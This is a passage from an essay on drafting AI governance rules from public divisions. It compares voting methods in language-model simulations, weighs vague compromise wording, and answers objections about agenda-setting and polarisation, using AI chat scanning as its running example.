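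Guaranteeing with 95% certainty that the result is right to within 10 percentage points takes far more, about 10,800 versions and as many strikes by the formula in the proof. In simulations, though, small samples did much better than the formula implies. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters and rank 100 statements on each of six political topics, and gave each voting method only 20 voters and 20 statements. They then measured how far, in percentage points, they would have to weaken the veto before no group could block the winner. On abortion, the averages were 0.08 points for a veto method, 0.75 for the Borda count, 1.08 for the Schulze rule and 8.65 for counting first choices.

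The Schulze rule thus did more than ten times worse than the veto, but one point is still very little. The kind of failure in the scanning example can happen but isn't typical. The Borda count's good result is useful for organisers of pairwise votes because the count is closely related to the win rate. An organiser could put several compromise versions to a pairwise vote and choose the one with the highest win rate, after checking that no large group ranks it near the bottom.

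Letting a language model write the compromise without a vote was riskier. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, a model that knew only the topic wrote abortion statements that averaged 27.8 points, worse than a statement picked at random (17.5). Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered the average to 10.7, compared with 0.13 for the veto method. Real people might react differently, but a drafter shouldn't assume that a moderate-sounding text is common ground.

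A compromise can also win broad support by being vague. Nearly everyone might accept "AI companies take appropriate steps against violence while respecting privacy", because supporters and opponents of scanning can each read it as agreeing with them. The drafter can check by asking both sides whether the text would allow a company to scan every chat. If they give opposite answers, the text hasn't resolved the conflict, and a court will have to settle it later.

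### Objections to drafting from divisions

**A split doesn't show which side is right.** If half the public opposed a safety test because of a false rumor, a compromise would weaken a good rule. Even without false beliefs, 57% support for scanning doesn't settle whether it violates the rights of the other 43%. So a divisiveness score can't replace a decision by someone who is accountable for it, though that person can use the score to see where a rule needs a justification. The reasons given by fresh participants also help the drafter distinguish factual mistakes, which can be corrected, from differences in values, which have to be answered.

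**One objection is that whoever picks the statements sets the agenda.** Collective Constitutional AI supports this objection, since the organisers wrote both of the opposing statements about liberty and the common good. OpenAI also says that its choice of requests shaped the feedback. Letting participants add statements and having opponents review the pool reduce the organiser's power but don't remove it. Publishing the data, as Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both did, helps more. Critics can then look for divisions that the organisers ignored, but not for those that no statement mentioned.

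Pairwise votes could also change who sets the agenda. Navarrete and colleagues cite research showing that politicians tend to take up the topics that partisan and politically active citizens discuss online, rather than those of the general public. They suggest that participation platforms could bring out what less active people care about. Their own unrepresentative sample suggests that an open website alone won't achieve this, though a vote with good quotas might.

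**Publicising divisions may harden them.** A headline such as "Public split over chat scanning" could make people pick a side on a question they had hardly considered. No one seems to have tested directly whether publishing a list of divisive statements has this effect, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Polarised discussion tends to make a topic seem more important, as mentioned earlier, but that doesn't mean it changes anyone's position. Members of the groups that used the Habermas machine moved closer together after dealing openly with their disagreement, but they were also working towards a joint statement, which readers of a headline don't do.

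This risk is a good reason to wait for fresh participants' answers before publishing anything, since announcing a division that came only from chance or a misreading could help create a real one. On scanning, the organiser could then report that 57% accept the clearer version and 33% reject it, give each side's main reasons in participants' own words, and list the related rules that both sides support.
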